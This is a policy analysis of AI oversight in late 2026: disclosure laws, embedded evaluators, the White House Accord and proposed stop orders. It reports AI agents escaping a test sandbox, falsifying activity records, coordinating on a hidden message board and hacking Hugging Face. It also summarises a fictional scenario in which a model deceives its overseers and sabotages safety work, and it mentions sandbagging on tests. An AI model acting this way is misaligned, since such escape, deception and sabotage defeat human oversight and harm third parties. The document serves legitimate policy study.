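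Coxon more or less concedes this. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", as quoted by Amuse on X, a political newsletter that sides with Sacks. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises the same interview and adds that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He feared that competition would force even a careful company to take more risk. He also says he is not a whistleblower, because he only said in public what AI researchers say in private.

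The disagreement is therefore about whether officials should act on such a forecast. Sacks wants documents, but an insider who supplied them would probably have broken a confidentiality agreement, with little legal protection. The public also had facts already, since OpenAI and METR had published their reports on the Hugging Face breach two weeks earlier. Carson (2026) points out in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that METR's access depended on OpenAI's permission. Carson runs a group that advocates regulation, but the investigators' own description of their terms supports him on this point.

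Sacks also charged that a funded network had orchestrated the reaction. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so somebody had briefed the paper in advance. Amuse on X reports that the first three accounts to quote the post, all within 15 minutes, belonged to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. It links these advocacy and research groups to Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A fund associated with Tallinn recommended more than $4 million in grants in 2025 for Encode AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute. The newsletter doesn't explain how the AI Policy Institute is connected to the AI Policy Network, where Wildeford works.

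Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who amplified his statements. His account fits the timing and means the publicity was at least partly planned, but it doesn't show that anyone planned the resignation. Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic intending to leave this way, but even Amuse on X declines to rely on that. Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks describing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, ten months before Coxon was publicly known, so Sacks had reached his conclusion before he had this evidence.

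Kingdon would have found the network unremarkable, because advocates with money and a finished proposal waited for a problem to get attention and then moved fast. The oil-spill and surveillance bills had supporters in place in the same way. The funding still matters to how much weight officials give the endorsements, because the same warning from three groups with a common donor shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

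Some critics suspect a commercial motive, because strict licensing could protect large developers from smaller rivals and from models that anyone can download. Lawmakers should check any bill for that effect. A commercial motive fits Coxon less well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its equity. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which a pause in development would probably make less valuable.

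Others wanted him to be more useful. Forlini (2026) complained that he didn't tell the public what to do. He did suggest to WIRED that OpenAI and Anthropic first agree on limits to recursive self-improvement, and that governments follow with wider agreements.

By late October, some members of Congress and White House staff were tired of AI executives alternating between promises of prosperity and predictions of doom, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), a news agency's summary of Axios' reporting. They also resented the companies' conflicting legislative proposals and accused Anthropic of withholding information about incidents that affected government websites. Their weariness is understandable, but it's a reason to demand better evidence from the companies, since officials who stop listening will learn even less about what happens there.

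### The leak in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo had already imagined a leak that worked much faster. In April 2025, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, its model Agent-4 does most of the company's research, and the safety team suspects that it is working against them. Tools that read the model's internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. Agent-4 also gets better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to the model, as if it had been sabotaging that work.

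In October an insider leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. The public learns that Agent-4 may be out of control, and that it could help make biological weapons and replace most office workers. A fifth of Americans soon name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments are furious that the United States had shown them only obsolete models, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by creating an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is about two months behind.

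The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after superficial fixes, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI systems kill humanity in 2030. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms the deception and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but the few committee members end up with enormous power. Both endings follow from the same leak, so even in the story, disclosure only changes who takes part in the decision.

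This is fiction written by people with a point of view, not evidence that a leak would have these effects. Its assumptions are useful because readers can compare them with what happened in autumn 2026.

| Assumption in "AI 2027" | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The insider leaks technical evidence about a particular model | Coxon had none; Axios had anonymous accounts; the best evidence came from reports that OpenAI had permitted |
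| One American company is clearly ahead | Amodei described the leading US developers as rarely more than a few months apart |
| The White House is already nervous and acts within weeks, without a new law | Trump called the fears a hoax and agreed a voluntary code with the companies |
| Foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause | A former British minister called for a treaty; China dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering" |

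The scenario was most accurate about public alarm and least accurate about the government. If a real memo like the one it describes leaked, the White House might react differently, but nothing in the events of autumn 2026 shows that it would.

### How disclosures can backfire

A company that has suffered one leak may let fewer people know about the next problem. After Snowden's leaks, for example, the NSA began requiring two people for sensitive system administration work and announced that it would eliminate about 90% of its system administrator jobs. Suppose each employee who knows about a dangerous test result independently has a 2% chance of reporting it outside the company. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If the company restricts the result to five people, the chance falls to about 10%. The same restriction might also protect real secrets from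 foreign spies, so it is hard for an outsider to object to it.

The people who still know may also be more afraid to speak, as OpenAI's three dismissed researchers warned. Basu also reports a fear inside the companies that people will come to see warnings about catastrophic risk as attacks on Trump. A Republican engineer might then keep quiet to avoid seeming partisan, and Republican legislators would have a political reason to ignore anyone who did speak.

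The last danger is a hasty law. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The government later used one of its sections to justify the phone-records programme that Snowden revealed, a use that many legislators who voted for the act said they had never intended. An AI law written in the weeks after a frightening leak could likewise give officials broad powers that they later use for something else, or focus so narrowly on that incident that it doesn't cover the next one. Drafting bills before a leak and giving them expiry dates both reduce this risk. The section behind the phone-records programme had an expiry date, and without it Congress might never have voted to end the programme.

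## What developers must show the government

A government that depends on insiders learns about a danger only when one of them is willing to risk their job. Disclosure laws should routinely give the government the same facts. Lawmakers must decide which developers such a law covers, what those developers must show, and who verifies it.

### Which developers to cover

Most laws on frontier models use training computation as a first test of which models they cover. The standard estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate the adjustments. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

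Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but below California's 10^26. The developer then spends another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so California's SB 53 covers the model only if later training counts.

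According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the total computing power includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

A developer could still dispute which computation counts toward the total. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation to generate the model's attempts. If the model generates each token once and trains on it once, generation takes two operations per parameter and training takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the extra 5 × 10^25 operations. Without that quarter, the total is 9.75 × 10^25, just under the threshold. SB 53's wording seems to include generation, though not explicitly. It also doesn't mention computation that a developer uses to have one model write training data for another.

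A published rule for counting training computation would settle most questions about which models SB 53 covers. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The department will also have to consider that better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation.

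SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a model above the compute threshold before it sold anything. The start-up would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a model on release. However, SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for ignoring those duties.

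Tested capability is closer than compute to what people worry about. Tests might have separated OpenAI's research prototype from GPT-5.6 Sol, which a compute threshold could not do. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies. That is usually the developer, and a model might also deliberately underperform on them. It seems best to use compute to determine who must test, and the results to determine what else those developers must do. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to define capability thresholds, but it lets each company choose its own.

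### What they must show

The basic document under SB 53 is the safety framework, which a large developer must publish and follow. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models, and handles the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. But the company decides how much danger triggers which safeguard, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that found a safeguard too slow could therefore drop it, explain why, and stay within the law.

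Risk assessments matter most before internal deployment, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. California's SB 53 makes large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Three months is a long gap if AI is speeding up the company's research. The developer's framework must describe how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the state an assessment before that use begins.

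A stricter law could require the full assessment before staff begin using a model for AI research. Developers would fairly object that they train many versions and can't stop to write a report on each, so the law would need to define how much a model has to change before it counts as new.

Incident reports have the clearest deadlines. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives developers two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

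A deadline doesn't help if the law's definition leaves out the incident. SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrower approach a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to mass casualties or enormous damage. The category closest to the breach covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and the agents did work on falsifying their activity records. But this category also requires evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which OpenAI could have disputed.

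Around 26 May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. If the definition had included this, the report would have been due by 29 May under New York's deadline, 31 May under the European five-day limit and 10 June under California's. Even under the latest deadline, a government would have been warned a month before the attack on Hugging Face began.

That assumes the clock starts when any team notices. OpenAI's incident leaders still didn't know about the agents' message board on 6 July, and a company could argue that it hasn't discovered something until its managers have. A better rule would start the clock when any employee responsible for safety, security or monitoring sees the evidence. Companies would then have a reason to make sure alerts reach managers.

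In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security controls. The first change would have addressed the July attack directly. The May escape is a harder case because the agents might not yet have threatened any particular third party.

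Test results reach the public mainly as summaries. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators when they release a model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted originals for five years. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so from 2027 the public will get only an annual digest of incidents with the names removed. This secrecy is defensible for a report that explains how to break into a system, but it means the Office of Emergency Services needs staff who can tell whether a summary has left out something important.

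### Who checks

Governments have tested some models themselves. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had access because Anthropic had agreed to it. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

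Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons, and they don't depend on developers for income. But they have to hire from the same small pool of people as developers, who can pay far more. They also work for politicians who may not want bad news about a national champion.

The federal approach still depends on cooperation. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, reduced from a planned 90-day review (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). A month may be enough to test for known dangers, but the review comes late if the company has already used the model internally for much longer.

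Private auditors could add capacity for oversight. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, but the final law dropped this requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, notes that earlier proposals also included a "kill switch" for some AI.

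California legislators took up AI auditing again in two other bills. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and it could make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Registration doesn't encourage developers to look for lenient auditors, but it gives them no reason to hire one at all. Newsom signed California's law on AI auditors in September 2026.

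An auditor who depends on a client's fees may hesitate to criticise that client. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* mentions critics who compare the conflicts of interest in AI evaluation with those in accounting and want state regulation instead. It also reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture owns Faculty, one of the outside evaluators Anthropic has chosen. That doesn't prove Faculty will be lenient, but a financial regulator would probably question an auditor whose parent company had such a large joint project with the client.

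### The evaluators who have moved in

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The first known team is at Anthropic, which announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work there.

Outside reviewers had previously seen much less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February risk report. For that review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. A reviewer in that position has to know what to ask and can miss a problem nobody mentioned, which someone inside the company could find by looking through incident records.

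According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architectures. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic and METR agreed on the categories for redaction in advance, and that the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

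Anthropic offers other evaluators less. It plans three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The third tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has started in the first tier and is checking what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

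OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other assessors followed a month later. Apollo's terms at OpenAI seem stricter than METR's at Anthropic in at least one way, the limit on publishing what employees say.

METR is unusually independent for an evaluator. Tom's Hardware reports that it takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, and METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its weakness is size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face agents alone left over 70,000 messages and files. Six evaluators spending two minutes on each would need almost ten weeks of full-time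 work to read them all. They would have to use AI tools to sort the material, as the METR investigators did, and those tools were often unreliable.

### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's delegates

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Another model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating nuclear plant. The inspectors are federal employees, and the NRC moves them after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. The operator must give them office space and immediate access to the plant, and may not warn its workers that an inspector is coming.

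Even so, resident inspectors can miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were on site.

Aviation shows what can happen when a company employs the people who check its safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' staff do much of the work to certify that an aircraft meets safety rules. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing had meanwhile changed the flight-control software later involved in both 737 MAX crashes, so that one activation could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change. In a Boeing survey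 that year, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic | Boeing's delegated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The federal government | A nonprofit | The manufacturer |
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | An agreement with Anthropic | FAA delegation |
| Main limit | Few people for a large plant | Few people; no customer data or model architectures | Their own managers control their careers |
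| Who can act on a finding | The NRC, which can penalise the operator | Anthropic, though METR can publish | The FAA, if the information reaches it |

METR's staff are much better placed than Boeing's delegates, because Anthropic doesn't pay them or decide their promotions. But Anthropic chose them, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement after a critical report. They also have no regulator behind them with the power to act on what they find.

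The FAA had reason to delegate, because Boeing had far more engineers who understood the aircraft. An AI regulator would face an even wider gap in expertise. It could reasonably rely on outside evaluators for much of the work if the government, not the developer, picked them and received their full findings. Nuclear inspectors also check plants against detailed technical standards, but AI has few so far.

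### The White House Accord

The main federal statement on AI oversight is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page, unenforceable agreement that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign.

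The Accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

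The accord's supporters think companies should take responsibility for their own technology. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as making each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also sees AI as a race with China in which there is probably no second place. On that view, any rule that delays American companies could cause the United States to lose.

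Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more developed argument for voluntary action, although he also wants legislation. He argues that when a company adopts a good practice, some recruits choose that company for that reason, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

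There is some evidence that voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and METR's team had started work within 33 days. OpenAI promised to match the commitment and signed agreements in November. SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was introduced, and it doesn't require embedded evaluators. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as they learn it doesn't work.

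A company that falls short of the Accord faces no penalty, and each signatory can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its talks. Competitors can copy a weaker version of a practice, and most job applicants won't read the contract.

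The more basic problem is that none of the four layers sends information to the government; the reports go to the company's board. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security during the Hugging Face breach, but the committee couldn't learn about the agents' message board from leaders who didn't know about it. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would be more useful if it also required the auditor's report to go to a regulator.

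Amodei proposes legislation that would go further than the Accord. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants limits on the speed of AI development, and the government would need to be able to stop a model to enforce them.

### What binds anyone in December 2026

| Measure | Binding on developers? | In force? | What the government gets | Maximum fine |
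|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Since January 2026 | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | $1 million per violation |
| California's law on AI auditors | Yes, for those it covers | Signed in September 2026; most California laws start the following January | Depends on its rules for auditors | Depends on the violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | From January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
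| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documents, incident reports and access for testing | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| June 2026 executive order | No, it asks for access | Yes | A month of access before release | None |
| White House Accord | No | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing | None |

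The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP must normally evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the largest European fine would be $150 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. But the European duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not cover a prototype used only inside an American research lab.

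No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. California's one major enforcement action relies on older, broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and unfair business practices. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Press accounts of the lawsuit mention no claim under SB 53, which is consistent with how little of the breach that law covers.

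Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If each of those counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, which would matter less to OpenAI than the court order. A court might count violations another way, though, such as by the number of people a false statement misled.

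OpenAI's spokesman answered that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has tested the allegations.

The dispute over documents bears most directly on disclosure. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena the same month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whichever account is fairer, about two months into the investigation Bonta was still asking for basic facts about incidents that OpenAI's own staff had on record.

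## When the government may stop a model

A stop order is a binding government order to halt the training, use or release of a model. Congress has never passed a law for that purpose, but in June 2026 the US government stopped two models anyway. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the company halted access to both because of new restrictions under export-control law. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

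Export controls exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, but this time the general public also lost access to Fable 5. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI strategy in Trump's White House, thought the government was right to worry about the model. But he complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a safety standard to apply. American export law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review, so Anthropic could expect little help from a judge.

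A law on stop orders would define in advance what triggers an order, how strong the evidence must be, and who decides. It would also specify what the developer must halt and for how long, how the developer can appeal, and how anyone confirms that it has obeyed.

### The proposals

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 outlines a law based on five principles. As Common Dreams summarises them, developers would assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, submit to independent tests, accept embedded evaluators, wait before using a new model to build its successor, and meet safety thresholds before advancing. The government could block a model that testers found unsafe.

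Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft in Congress, after Politico had obtained a copy. The other main proposals are:

- the FRONTIER Act, the bill that six House members from both parties introduced in July
- the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran
- the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025
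- the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating. They haven't published a text, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the options under discussion.

The table compares these with two powers that already exist.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides, and on what proof | What can be halted | Duration, appeal or penalty |
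|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Failed safety tests, or a model too powerful to contain easily | The government, after independent tests | Development and release | Temporary halts to development |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | The Commerce Secretary applies; a federal judge decides without deferring to the department | Development, internal use and release | 45 days; renewal requires fresh proof |
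| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary | Development and deployment | Civil or criminal penalties for disobeying |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, such as a loss of control | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Operation of systems offered to others | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
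| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 FLOP of training, until the developer complies with a testing programme | The Energy Department runs the tests; it needs no proof of danger | Deployment | Daily fines |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | A model the government considers unsafe | Commerce, with federal courts involved | Release | Companies could challenge the decision in court |
| EU AI Act | The Commission finds a restriction "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission | Availability on the EU market | No fixed limit; EU courts can review it; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
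| US export controls, June 2026 | Security fears, with no published standard | The administration | Access to two models | Lifted after 18 days; little court review |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bars developers from releasing a model until they have taken part in the tests, whereas the other American bills let a model stay in use until the government acts. The Energy Department could also demand code, training data and the model's weights (its trained parameters), according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a developer that complied could apparently release a model even if it had done badly in the tests. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit worried about human extinction, still welcomed the bill as the foundation for a permanent regulator.

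None of these bills had passed by early December, and all will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Trump is likely to veto such a bill, since he said in September that existing powers were adequate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

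### How much the government must prove

Critics of Anthropic's draft object most to its standard of proof. According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary must personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government must explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no less restrictive measure would prevent it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the judge must also consider the harm an order would do to the developer. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of refusing an order.

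The requirement that a risk be imminent may be the hardest to meet, because safety tests mostly measure how often a model misbehaves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded models taking unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. A rate of 8% is worrying, but a judge can't tell from it when anybody will get hurt. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If so, the government may find it hardest to explain the danger from the most capable models.

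Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending", the draft's wording. With 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A cyberattack almost certain to seriously injure 51 people next week would clearly count.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wrote that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also stressed that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model, and thezvi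 accepts that this is a big improvement on earlier rules.

Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. In thezvi's view, that comparison supports a stronger power, because a court can temporarily close a dangerous workplace before the employer knows about the case.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered (AFP, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act but could see an honest reason to make it weaker, since a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse a broad emergency power.

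The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that in June he wanted the release of models that failed safety tests "blocked or reversed". In November he again asked for a broad power. Cimino explained that some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to become legal text. Bullock liked the November essay but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, and predicted the company would keep opposing strong bills.

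One compromise would let an agency stop a model immediately for a short period, perhaps ten days, and require a court to approve anything longer. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence, but they couldn't keep a model stopped for months on suspicion alone.

### What an order can reach

None of the measures in the table would clearly have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July. The damage was far below the thresholds in Anthropic's draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU's power mostly concern models that companies are preparing to release to customers. Amodei's risk assessment before internal deployment is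 the measure most likely to have stopped the attack, but only if the assessor had noticed the flaws in the sandbox.

The government may also act too slowly. Anthropic's draft bill would give an outside evaluator who found an imminent danger up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on Hugging Face's servers to gaining administrator access. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government could use a kill switch quickly enough against a cyberattack.

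In an emergency like that, the developer has to shut the model down itself. The Kill Switch Act would help by requiring developers to maintain the technical means to do so. A government order is better suited to a danger that lasts for weeks. For example, OpenAI resumed testing two days after its staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and a regulator who knew this could have ordered the company to wait.

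The debate has paid much less attention to how a government would confirm that a company had stopped. Anyone can check whether a public service still works, but training and internal use happen on the company's own machines. Inspectors could not rely on electricity use alone, because it might barely change if the company stopped one training run as ordered and used the same chips for something else. They would need records of what the chips were doing and where copies of the model were, and probably someone on site to check those records. Embedded evaluators could do that checking if the law allowed them to report to the government.

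### The waiting period

The speed limit proposed in Amodei's essay would apply even if no one had shown that a model was dangerous. A developer that finished training a powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a more capable one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next.

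Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the policy as experimental. Staff can still use the new model for safety research during the wait.

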